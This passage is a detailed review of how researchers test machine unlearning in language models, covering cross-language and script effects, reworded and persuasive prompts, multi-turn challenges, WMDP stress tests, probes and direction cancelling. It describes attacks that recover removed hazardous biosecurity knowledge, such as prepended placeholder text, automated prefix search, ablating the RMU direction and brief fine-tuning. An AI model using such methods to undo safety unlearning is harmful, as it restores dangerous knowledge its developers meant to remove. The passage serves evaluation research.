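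The obvious remedy is to make a model unlearn the facts in every language, but this has a drawback. The researchers tried it on nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages, and another model graded their free-form answers in all six.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that reveal the whole fact | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| The best three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
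| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Even after unlearning in all six languages, roughly one answer in seven still gave the complete fact, so some facts can be recovered from these models without changing language. Skow and colleagues also developed a method for choosing three languages in advance, based on how similarly the model represents harmless questions in each. Compared with an average choice of three, this method reduced residual access in the languages left out by 7.8% to 27.3%.

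### Changing only the script or the phrasing

Changing a question's script is a smaller test than translating it, because the language stays the same. Hindi speakers usually write in the Devanagari script but often use the Latin alphabet online. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using questions in romanised Hindi and answers in Devanagari, then asked it which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

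The answer was in Devanagari both times, so the training had made it improbable after one spelling of the question and left it almost certain after the other. In further runs with two model families, unlearning also worked much better when the training and test questions used the same script. Using the same script lowered the likelihood of the answer by an additional factor of about 400 on average with SimNPO and nearly 4,000 with RMU. But these runs lasted only 100 training steps, and longer training might have spread the effect further.

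Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that whether unlearning in English carried over to Hindi also depended on the script. They used TOFU's statistical test, which counts the facts as forgotten if the p-value is above 0.1. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English (0.257), Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and romanised Hindi (0.174), but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari (0.040). Bilingual reviewers found that 96.5% of a sample of the Devanagari translations preserved the facts, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the failure.

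The p-values 0.040 and 0.174 are fairly close, and a p-value doesn't measure how much a model remembers. The results in the other direction are more convincing. After unlearning in Devanagari, the model passed in Devanagari but scored 0.0017 in English and less than 0.000001 in Italian. Lizzo and Heck conclude that a developer who makes a privacy claim should test such changes of language and wording separately from the original questions.

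Rephrasing a question in the same language can also affect the result. Skow and colleagues prepared English questions in up to 25 forms, including the original wording, and compared how probable each form made the correct answer after unlearning with SimNPO. Versions that changed a modal verb, such as "could" or "might", ranked first in all three models and won 67.6% of their comparisons with other forms.

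This ranking doesn't show that modal verbs get around unlearning, because the versions with modal verbs had won even more comparisons before unlearning (77.7%), and only 28 questions had such a version. The forms whose win rates rose after unlearning are better evidence of a gap in it. For example, the win rate rose from 37.3% to 44.2% for questions with a reorganised sentence structure, and from 53.7% to 58.1% for questions recast as requests or statements. These increases are modest compared with the effect of script in the Hindi experiment.

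### A shared store or a copy in every language

These failures could mean that a model keeps a separate copy of each fact for every language, or that it keeps one shared representation, which each language reaches or expresses through some weights of its own. An earlier study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), tried to distinguish these possibilities by removing different parts of the weights.

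One study translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, with romanised versions of Chinese and Hindi, and tested seven unlearning methods on several families of models. Most methods failed when tested in a language other than the one used for unlearning. In the multilingual models, however, six of the seven failed TOFU's test even when both unlearning and testing were in English, so their failures in Spanish are weak evidence about how forgetting spreads between languages.

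The exception was the researchers' own method, UNLEARN. It first trains a small set of weight changes that improve the model's performance on the targeted facts, one layer at a time. Call these changes T. It then removes the components of T that overlap with changes needed for related tasks, which leaves T′. Finally, it subtracts a mixture of the two from the model's original weights W:

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

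The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between thorough forgetting and protection of related abilities.

When Lizzo and Heck calculated these changes separately for each language, the results overlapped substantially. Removing the common part, which they called the shared subspace, made the model pass the forgetting test in every language while largely preserving its general abilities. When they removed only the part specific to one language, the model passed in that language, with almost no effect on the others.

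The results fit a shared representation that each language needs some of its own weights to use. Separate, complete copies for each language should have survived the removal of the shared part, and if there were only a single shared store with no language-specific weights, removing the leftover part should have done nothing. The results don't prove that removing the shared part erased the facts, since the forgetting test covers only the model's outputs.

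Xiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing a model's activations before and after unlearning. They found little change in how the early and middle layers aligned questions across languages. The differences were mainly in the later layers, which turn the internal representation into words of a particular language. This suggested that unlearning had interfered more with the model's expression of the facts than with its knowledge of them.

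Their main method trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the true answer. To see whether they could reverse these denials, the researchers made a second model unlearn different authors and averaged the change this made to its activations on English questions. Subtracting that average from the original unlearned model's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, and it also restored some answers in the other languages. Because the adjustment came from different authors, it could not have supplied the answers. The researchers chose its strength using the forgotten questions, however, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could expect.

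In one of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and only 11 in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. They attribute this to a shared representation that English questions can reach even when the model can't express the answer in English.

The alphabet may matter as well. Unlearning in English also cut a German-taught model's score by 41 points, but it cut a Russian-taught model's score by only 10 and had no measurable effect on a Chinese-taught model. Turkish and German use the Latin alphabet, as English does, and training may have linked "I don't know" partly to the spelling of an author's name. That would also help explain why forgetting in English carried over better to Hindi in the Latin alphabet than to Hindi in Devanagari.

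In all of these experiments, a model learned invented facts shortly before unlearning, mostly in a single language. Models learn real facts during pre-training, often from text in many languages, and may store them differently, as Lizzo and Heck acknowledge. A fact that appears often in Spanish sources could have a more independent Spanish representation than any fact in TOFU.

### The Assistant in 31 languages

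The other explanation depends on whether a model has the same Assistant in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied Lu and colleagues' procedure for finding the Assistant Axis to 31 languages. They translated 30 roles and 50 questions, then used Qwen3-32B's answers in each language to calculate a direction from the model's other characters to the Assistant.

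The Assistant direction differed between languages, which suggests that the Assistant is not identical in all of them. Cosine similarity to the English direction averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. Random variation in the answers explains only a small part of the difference, since two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had 0.886. The directions still had much in common. In 26 languages, the word most closely associated with the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies".

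The similarity depended strongly on how much text exists in a language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The average similarity to English was 0.846 for languages with plenty of text, 0.777 for those with a moderate amount and 0.577 for those with little. The directions were also shorter in languages with less text, so the Assistant's activations differed less from those of other characters. The rank correlation with a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.774 for similarity and 0.904 for length.

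They also measured where the model's ordinary answers fell along the English axis. Answers in languages with less text were further from the Assistant end. In all 30 other languages, the average answer fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues' method would enforce for English, so using that method as a safeguard with its English settings would alter ordinary answers in every one of them. In tests with harmful requests, pushing the model away from the Assistant along a language's own direction increased harmful answers slightly more than pushing it along the English one.

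These measurements support the idea that the Assistant is weaker in some languages, but a model that writes poor Swahili could produce much the same pattern. Qwen fully took on the assigned role in 82% of its answers in languages with plenty of text, but in only 38% in languages with little. If the model plays a ghost badly, its ghost will resemble its Assistant, and the distance between them will shrink. Yoo and colleagues found the same trends when they included all the answers, but that result doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because weak language skills would affect those answers too. No human checked the translations.

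Chinese was an exception to the trend. It has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, yet its Assistant direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any language with plenty of text. The Chinese direction was also the longest of all 31, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. By these measures, Qwen's Assistant is unusually distinct from its other characters in Chinese, and it differs from them in a different way than it does in other languages.

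Yoo and colleagues suggest that censorship could be part of the reason. Training Qwen to censor political subjects may have made rule-following a larger part of the Chinese Assistant, and "adherence" was one of the words associated with the Assistant end in Chinese. Another possible reason is that Alibaba probably trained Qwen on a larger share of Chinese text than the web archive contains. The censorship explanation would be more convincing if the exception were absent from Gemma and Llama, whose developers had no obvious reason to train them to censor Chinese political subjects.

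### Invented authors and censored subjects

The persona explanation adds little for the invented authors. The Assistant had no reason to protect information about Kalkidan Abera, and the three methods that Skow and colleagues tested don't train it to refuse or deny anything. The researchers measured the probability of an answer they supplied, so whether the model would give that answer unprompted mattered less than it would in a conversation. English was also among RMU's worst languages, though the Assistant should be well established in it. The evidence fits unlearning that affected particular languages, scripts and wordings but left the same fact accessible through others.

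The experiments by Xiang and colleagues are less clear, because their main method trained the Assistant to say "I don't know", and that habit might have carried over from one language to another. But a persona explanation would also have to explain why English training had a large effect on the Turkish-taught model and none on the Chinese-taught one. The alphabet shared by English and Turkish is a simpler explanation. The researchers also saw similar patterns with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to deny knowing the answer.

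Suppose Qwen describes a censored event truthfully in English but gives the official version in Chinese. It may have read more about the event in English, its training may have suppressed mainly the Chinese wording, or the Assistant may be stricter in Chinese. Refusal seems to work similarly in many languages. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, though another study found that the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

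A researcher could keep the question in Chinese and replace the Assistant with the "Unbiased AI" text that Casademunt and colleagues used, also in Chinese. If the model then produced the missing facts, it could have expressed them in Chinese all along, which would favour an explanation based on the Assistant or the chat layout. If the facts appeared only in English, whichever character was speaking, it would be more likely that the model stores or expresses them differently in the two languages.

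Neither test works in a language the model barely understands. On a four-option reading test that Skow and colleagues report, Qwen3-4B scored 91.4% in English and 27.4% in Igbo, where guessing would give 25%. Such a model's failure to give a fact in Igbo is not evidence that unlearning removed it. If the model answers a question in Igbo that it refuses in English, it may have failed to recognise the subject, and the answer may be wrong. An evaluator can check for this by asking, in the same language, about similar facts that nobody tried to remove. If the model gets those wrong too, its failure on the targeted facts doesn't show whether unlearning worked.

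## Reworded questions, added context and lucky guesses

A user can reword a question, put other text before it or dispute the first answer, all without changing the language or the speaker. Researchers have tried all of these on unlearned models and recovered anywhere from almost all of the unlearned knowledge to none. The results vary partly because the unlearning methods differed and partly because the researchers scored answers differently.

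### Eight tests of a model that had unlearned Harry Potter

In 2024, Lynch and colleagues ran eight tests on the "Who's Harry Potter" model, which had learned to replace details from the books with generic ones. Its makers, Eldan and Russinovich, judged it by its "familiarity" with the books. In this test, the model continues a short passage and GPT-4 grades the continuation. A continuation gets 1 point for a name or detail unique to the books and absent from the prompt, 0.2 for typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, 77% below the original model.

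| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the passages into Spanish and Russian | Both models scored much lower, and the unlearned one stayed below the original |
| Role-play and appeals | Cast the model as an expert on the books, or made an emotional appeal | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Added context | Put the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
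| Retraining | Fine-tuned the model on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000 sentences, familiarity came close to the original model's usual score |
| Trivia | Asked 1,239 questions, with short answers or a choice of two | The unlearned model beat the original on short answers and came close to it on two-option questions |
| Probes | Trained simple classifiers to find the right answer in the activations | Accuracy was equal on easy questions and slightly lower on hard ones |
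| Feigned ignorance | Told the original model to act as if it didn't know the books | Its familiarity fell, but not to the unlearned model's level |
| Related subjects | Measured familiarity with five subjects, including English mythology and the making of the films | Familiarity fell in four of the five |

The unlearning seemed fairly effective when measured by familiarity alone. Translation and role-play recovered little, and the model feigned ignorance better than the original did when instructed to. But the trivia questions suggested that it had forgotten very little. Lynch and colleagues explain that a model has to write words specific to Harry Potter to score well on familiarity, which the unlearning had trained it not to do, while a two-option question requires only the letter A or B.

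Guessing gets half of the two-option trivia questions right. The wrong options in the easy set were also less plausible and less closely tied to the books, so someone who had never read them could have eliminated many, and a probe could have learned to do the same. The short answers are better evidence because those questions gave no options. The rise in familiarity after a summary is weaker evidence. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the longer one named Dumbledore, Voldemort and several other characters, whom a model could mention again without remembering them from the books.

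### Persuasive wording and lenient judges

Shah and Le (2025) later tested the same unlearning method with persuasive prompts in *The Limits of Obliviate*. They wrote 300 prompts about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as an emotional appeal, as a logical argument, and as an appeal to authority. They gave all 1,200 prompts, originals and rewrites, to four unlearned models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Three other language models judged what share of each response was factual.

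The factual share averaged 14.8% for plain prompts, 24.5% for prompts that invoked an authority and 3.1% for emotional appeals. The authority prompts raised the share by 128% in the smallest model and by 15% in the largest. Shah and Le suggest that larger models are less affected by persuasion, but four models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

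A more serious problem is that the judges' instructions did not mention Harry Potter. The judges had to say what percentage of the text was objectively verifiable, what percentage was subjective or unverifiable, and what percentage was fabricated. A true sentence about London would therefore have counted as factual, and a correct statement about a spell might have counted as fabricated.

The rewritten prompts also differed in content. The authority prompts scored 9.3 times as high as the plain ones on a measure that rises when a prompt names more characters and places close to the centre of the story. Shah and Le interpret this as persuasion activating more of the model's knowledge, but the measure describes the prompt, so the authority prompts may have given the models more information about the story. To isolate the effect of persuasion, an experimenter would have to keep the same names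 in every version.

*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) describes a search for leaks that uses stricter scoring than the familiarity measure. A detail counts only if it is a proper noun from the seven books. Names already in the question, generic terms such as "wand" and invented entities that sound right don't count. Under the familiarity measure, 45 continuations out of 100 that mention only wizards get the same total as nine that name something from the books.

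### Correcting for guesses

Most other tests of rewording use WMDP, the four-option test of hazardous knowledge, on which guessing gives about 25%. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4 × accuracy − 1)/3

If accuracy rises from 28% to 40%, an increase of less than half, the share of answers the model seems to know therefore rises fivefold, from 4% to 20%.

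The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess. A model that can always eliminate two options but never decide between the other two will score 50% and appear to know a third of the answers. The formula can also underestimate knowledge, because a model that has learned to answer "C" to everything will score about 25% and appear to know nothing, even if its weights encode the answers.

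Small differences may also be luck. The biosecurity part of WMDP has just under 1,300 questions, so a model that only guesses will usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, guessing alone will produce a little over 27% on average. Several of the studies below report a maximum over many prompts, so readers should ignore gains of two or three points in those studies.

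### Irrelevant text and rephrased questions

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with about 20 versions of the biosecurity questions. The versions included conversations, poems, translations, rewordings in simpler vocabulary, and the original questions with irrelevant text in front.

For most methods, none of the versions made much difference. RMU's score stayed near 30%, and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to undo its unlearning, stayed between about 27% and 31%, although it had also damaged the model's general abilities. The clear exception was ELM, which trains a model to imitate its own answers as a novice in the subject. The score of Zephyr-7B trained with ELM rose from about 30% to 57.3% when the researchers put meaningless Hindi placeholder text before the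 English question.

After the correction for guessing, the known share rose from about 7% to 43%, compared with 55% for the original model. The placeholder text was unrelated to biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. Three other ELM models also improved considerably, reaching 47% to 59%.

The effect seems to depend on the added text rather than the language of the question. Translating the questions into Hindi left the ELM model at 28%, while adding irrelevant text in English or Latin raised it to about 39%. Jang and colleagues don't know why added Hindi text worked best, but suggest that the way it splits into tokens may interfere with the trained suppression. The model's character stayed the same throughout, so this recovery supports the idea that unusual context alone can disrupt suppression. None of the prompts cast the model as an expert, which would have been the obvious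 persona test for a method that trains it to imitate a novice.

### Why two studies appear to disagree about RMU

Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU was robust to changes in the prompt. A year earlier, Doshi and Stickland (2024) had reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple prompting could double the RMU model's score. Both studies used the same public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and measured almost the same accuracy before changing the prompt, so the disagreement is mainly about scoring.

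The unlearned model often replies with something other than A, B, C or D. Doshi and Stickland count such replies as wrong, so the scores they report start well below 25%. Jang and colleagues also report which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, whatever it writes.

| Prompt | Questions answered with a letter | Correct, counting other replies as wrong | Correct among those answered | Correct by most probable letter |
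|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Doshi and Stickland) | about 37% | 14.6% | 39.1% | not reported |
| Translated into Hindi (Doshi and Stickland) | about 91% | 29.3% | 32.1% | not reported |
| Original (Jang and colleagues) | 37% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 30.2% |
| Latin text added (Jang and colleagues) | 47% | 19.3% | 40.6% | 33.4% |

Translation doubled the score because the model answered more than twice as many questions, though it got a smaller share of them right. The extra answers look mostly like guesses, so the doubling is poor evidence of recovered knowledge. Even the prompt with Latin text, which helped most by the letter measure, raised the known share only from 7% to 11%.

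Some knowledge still remained after RMU. When the model answered an original question with a letter, it was right nearly 39% of the time, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck over several hundred questions. When it didn't answer with a letter, its most probable letter was correct 25% of the time. The remaining knowledge seems to lie in the questions that the unlearning disrupted least, and rewording did little to improve accuracy on the rest.

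Doshi and Stickland's most dramatic results are for LLMU, a form of gradient ascent. The LLMU version of Llama-3-8B scored 3.0% on biosecurity questions and 37.4% after the questions were translated into Hindi. It answered only about one in 20 of the original questions but roughly three-quarters of the translated ones. It got 48.6% of those answers right, so this model still had much of the knowledge. The largest percentage gain, 1,750%, is much weaker evidence of retained knowledge. The score on cybersecurity questions rose from about 1% to 17.8%, which is still below what a model would get by guessing at random on every question.

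### Asking the model to think again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked the model a biosecurity question and then challenged its answer. In one version, they asked it to reconsider without saying whether it had been right. In another, they told it when it was wrong and barred it from choosing the same option again.

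Guessing is easier after a wrong option is ruled out. A random guesser gets a quarter of the questions right on the first attempt and a third of the rest on the second, for a total of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 50%. The table gives the scores for versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | With the wrong option barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% |
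| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% |
| NPO with a retain set | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The request to reconsider is the cleaner test because it contains no information about the answer, so the chance of guessing correctly stays at 25%. It raised the NPO model's known share from almost nothing to 37%, compared with 56% for the original model's first answers. The Zephyr models gained less, and no unlearned version exceeded 37% accuracy.

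Each model may have initially given the same letter for nearly every question. That would explain why several quite different models had almost identical first scores, around 24.9%. With its first choice barred, the gradient-ascent model in the table chose correctly on two-thirds of the questions it had missed, twice the rate expected from guessing. Its probabilities for the other letters apparently still reflected the facts, so its low first score may have measured little more than a tendency to choose one letter.

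Pan and Wang also had the model answer five other questions before the test question, with a simulated user correcting its mistakes. This raised scores by at most about 10 points. In the Llama models, questions on sociology helped about as much as questions on biosecurity. In most of the Zephyr models, the subject mattered more. One NPO version rose from 25.0% to 35.0% after multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, but only to 26.1% after similar questions on sociology.

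General ability also improved. The NPO model in the table scored 57.4% on a broad academic test before unlearning, 30.0% afterward, and 36.7% after the sociology questions. Unlearning had evidently damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the conversation repaired some of that damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar case, where retraining partly repaired a collapsed model without restoring the targeted knowledge. Hazardous facts did return in Pan and Wang's tests, but a general repair may be part of the reason.

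RMU resisted both kinds of challenge, partly because the model hardly responded to them. When told that an answer was wrong, the Llama version chose a different one only 17.6% of the time. Asking it five questions on biosecurity first lowered its score on the broad academic test from 55.2% to 23.0%. Since those questions left the model unable to answer questions on other subjects too, its failure to give hazardous facts afterwards is weak evidence that it lacks them.

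### The stress tests of August 2026

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) adds two checks to WMDP. The first is the best score from three kinds of attack. Two of these use conversation, and the third searches automatically for a string of tokens to put before the question, which requires access to the model's weights. The second check is a set of 100 harmless questions in each domain, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The table gives the biosecurity results for Llama-3-8B. OrthoGrad is a form of unlearning that tries to avoid changes that would affect retained material.

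| Method | Plain questions | Strongest attack | Harmless questions on nearby subjects | Broad academic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1% | | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 53.8% |

On plain questions, RMU and SimNPO look equally successful. Under attack, the known share for SimNPO rises from 1% to 47%, while for RMU it reaches only 4%, which could be luck. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU erases knowledge more robustly. But the RMU model had also lost much of its harmless knowledge, with the known share on nearby subjects falling from 100% to 26%. The tests don't show whether the hazardous facts were gone or the model could no longer use anything it knew about biology. Widespread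 damage is not the whole explanation, though, because the RMU version of Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its general ability and still reached only 36.4% under attack.

Ordinary examples sometimes raised scores more than the attacks did. Zephyr's ELM version scored 26.6% on plain questions and 54.1% under the strongest attack. It reached 55.8% when the researchers put school and college biology questions, with their answers, before the test question. Examples of hazardous questions raised it only to 39.7%. Perhaps a series of correct answers in ordinary biology led the model to write again as someone who knows the subject, while hazardous text triggered the suppression again. The same kind of context did not raise scores for the other methods.

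For the Llama models, the automated search was the strongest attack on every method, but the recovered answers may not all have come from the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Specifying the correct options for 55% of the biosecurity test takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

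They then showed that a string can carry at least some of the answers. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy to search for a string. With this string before the questions, the ordinary version of the model improved from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never trained on the answers. This was an extreme case, because the search had access to a model that had memorised the whole test. The usual attack has a similar but weaker source of answers, since it steers the unlearned model towards the activations of the original one, which still has the knowledge.

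Feng and colleagues also found that the attack brought accuracy close to its original level when they measured which answer letter the model preferred, but had little effect when they measured the probability of each answer's full text. An attack that recovers the correct letter may therefore be of limited use to someone who needs an explanation.

### Correct answers that are not recovered knowledge

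Besides luck, a correct answer may come from the prompt itself rather than from knowledge that unlearning left behind. Diamant and colleagues tried another automated method, in which one language model rewrites prompts until they work on the target. Some rewritten prompts stated the answer outright, which the researchers could detect. Others gave background that pointed to the correct option, and the researchers dropped the method because they could not reliably filter these out.

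A model can also infer an answer from material it was supposed to keep. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich report that their model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They describe such leaks as knowledge anyone could get from Wikipedia and note that the text they used for unlearning did not cover everything outside the books. A model trained on the web but not on the books would probably name Hogwarts too, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised to remove.

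A model can sometimes infer the answers to questions about invented facts. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy improved on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. Facts about one invented author should not reveal another's birthplace, so the model must have learned regularities in how the questions were written. Examples in a prompt might convey the same regularities, which is one reason to be cautious when adding examples raises a score.

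Prompting the model to play an obliging expert can also make it guess when it would otherwise say it doesn't know, and some of those guesses will be right. The number of correct answers then rises, much as it did when RMU answered more questions after translation. Evaluators should therefore report wrong answers and non-answers alongside correct ones.

Repeated sampling makes lucky answers more likely to appear. A model guessing at random among five plausible answers has a 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) generated 1,000 questions about Harry Potter and selected 103 for which the original and unlearned models gave similar probability scores. The researchers drew 20 answers to each from the unlearned model and found some that were entirely correct. This shows that the model could produce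 the facts, but not how often it would do so on questions chosen at random.

### Controls for a claimed recovery

Repeated sampling is still necessary, because a single answer can miss a fact that the model gives one time in five. The evaluator should count how often the correct answer appears and compare this with a retain-only reference. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, changing the order of the answer options. The unlearned models got 25% of the supposedly forgotten questions right, which could easily pass for guesswork, but the reference got only 6%.

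Khan and colleagues also found that the reference model itself can be flawed. One popular test had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well. A reference model trained only on the retain set would have learned much of what it was never supposed to see.

The reference model also needs to receive the altered prompt. As an invented example, suppose that the prompt raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 28% to 40%, which raises its known share from 4% to 20%. If the same prompt raises the reference's accuracy from 25% to 34%, the reference's apparent known share rises from 0% to 12%. Because the reference never trained on the material, that 12% must come from hints, inference or cues in the questions. Only the remaining 8 percentage points are evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind, compared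 with 4 before the prompt changed. An evaluator who tested only the unlearned model would report a gain of 16 points in known share, although the gain over the reference was only 4.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should compare the two models' internal representations as well as their answers. For the Harry Potter books and the knowledge in WMDP, however, researchers have no matching model that never learned the material. They can test whether the altered prompt raises scores in general by running it on the original model, and they can also run it on an older or smaller model that does no better than chance. They can also ask about invented characters or substances in the same style to see whether the prompt makes the model answer when there is nothing to know. None of these checks fully replaces a matching model, because a weak model may miss a hint that the unlearned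 one can use.

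## Looking inside the model and retraining it

The tests so far rely on what a model writes, or which answer it prefers, when asked a question. Researchers who have the weights can also train a small program, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's activations. They can cancel a direction in the activations and see whether the model begins to answer, or fine-tune the model on text that lacks the fact and then ask again. A fact recovered in any of these ways was still in the weights, even if the Assistant or another character denied knowing it.

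### Reading the answer from the activations

To build a probe, a researcher runs many questions through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the right answer from those numbers. Most probes are linear, so they only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe does well on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations probably contained the answers.

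The usual objection is that the probe may have learned the answers itself, since it trains on correct answers and can also pick up regularities in the questions. If the correct option tends to be the longest, a probe can learn to choose long options even when the model has no knowledge of the subject. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) restates the rule that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with a null, the score it would get if the knowledge were absent. The best null is the same probe trained on a retain-only reference model, whose activations reflect the length of the options but not the forgotten facts. Shuffling the training answers takes less compute, but it breaks their link to option length as well as to the knowledge, so it can't show whether the original probe relied on length.

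*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study of models that write code, shows why the null matters. The researchers used four unlearning methods to stop models with about 7 billion parameters from using outdated library functions. After every method, a linear probe distinguished outdated code from current code as well as it had in the original model. The probe may only have detected the different function names in the two kinds of code, which any model reading them would represent. A small amount of further training also made the models write outdated code again, across two model families and two libraries. This is better evidence that the knowledge survived, provided that the new training examples didn't contain the outdated functions.

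Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained probes that write whole answers. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's last step, which turns activations into words, and learns to do the same from an earlier layer. The researchers trained the probes on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. The probes revealed substantial leakage in models unlearned with RMU, where linear probes had suggested there was none.

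In one example, the question is when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO wrote 2004, while a probe on one of its last layers gave 2005, the year in the forgotten news story. But the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which the model could have learned from many other pages. The probe's answer could be based on that alone, so even a held-out question doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the forgotten text.

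Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can hide a fact from its output while keeping it in the activations. In its last step, the model multiplies its activations R by a matrix W and adds constants b, which gives a score for every possible token:

scores = W·R + b

The model then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose there is a direction v for which W·v is the same number, λ, for every token. Moving the activations a distance t along v raises every score by tλ, which has no effect on the output, but a probe could still read t. A model could therefore encode the answer in t without revealing it. The proof shows that such hiding is possible, and the probes provide evidence, subject to the usual objection, that something similar happens in practice.

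A probe can find nothing even when the model still has the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to earlier layers. It involves no training, so it can't learn the answers itself. In the original Zephyr-7B, the best layer gave the right option for 66.2% of the WMDP biosecurity questions. In the public RMU version, the figure was 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy from the same weights by other means. RMU scrambles the activations when hazardous text appears, so a method that reads those activations picks up mostly noise. The weights may still be able to produce the answer when the activations are undisturbed.

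Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, avoid training a probe altogether. They take a question that names its subject, such as Harry Potter, and a second version with the name replaced by something anonymous, then subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δ = h(question) − h(anonymous version)

The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the differences were much more consistent for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 about TOFU's fictitious authors. But TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so the 100 questions must cover at least five people. Differences for several subjects might scatter more than those for one fictional world, even in a model that knew them all.

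Peleg and colleagues then applied the measure to about 45 unlearned models. Models with more scattered differences tended to reveal less unlearned knowledge when the prompt included examples, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. The relationship was different for other kinds of attack. A correlation of that size may help a developer decide which models to test further, but it can't show that a particular model has lost a fact.

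### Cancelling a direction

Erasing the direction that controls refusal makes a chat model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning depends on a similar direction. At each layer, they averaged the activations that hazardous questions produced in the original Zephyr-7B and in an unlearned version, took the difference, and removed that direction while the unlearned version was answering. They also ran several other tests on versions trained with RMU, NPO and DPO. They used the DPO version as a comparison because it had been trained in the ordinary way to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects. The original model scored 64.4%.

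| Test on hazardous biology questions | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Text found by automated search, placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Setting selected weights to zero | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Cancelling a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

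Cancelling the direction completely undid RMU on this test. RMU trains the model to push its activations for hazardous text towards one fixed random vector, so the average difference between the two models' activations should lie close to that vector. The high score shows that the rest of the activations still carried what the model needed, since removing the vector would have left nothing useful if the training had replaced the activations entirely.

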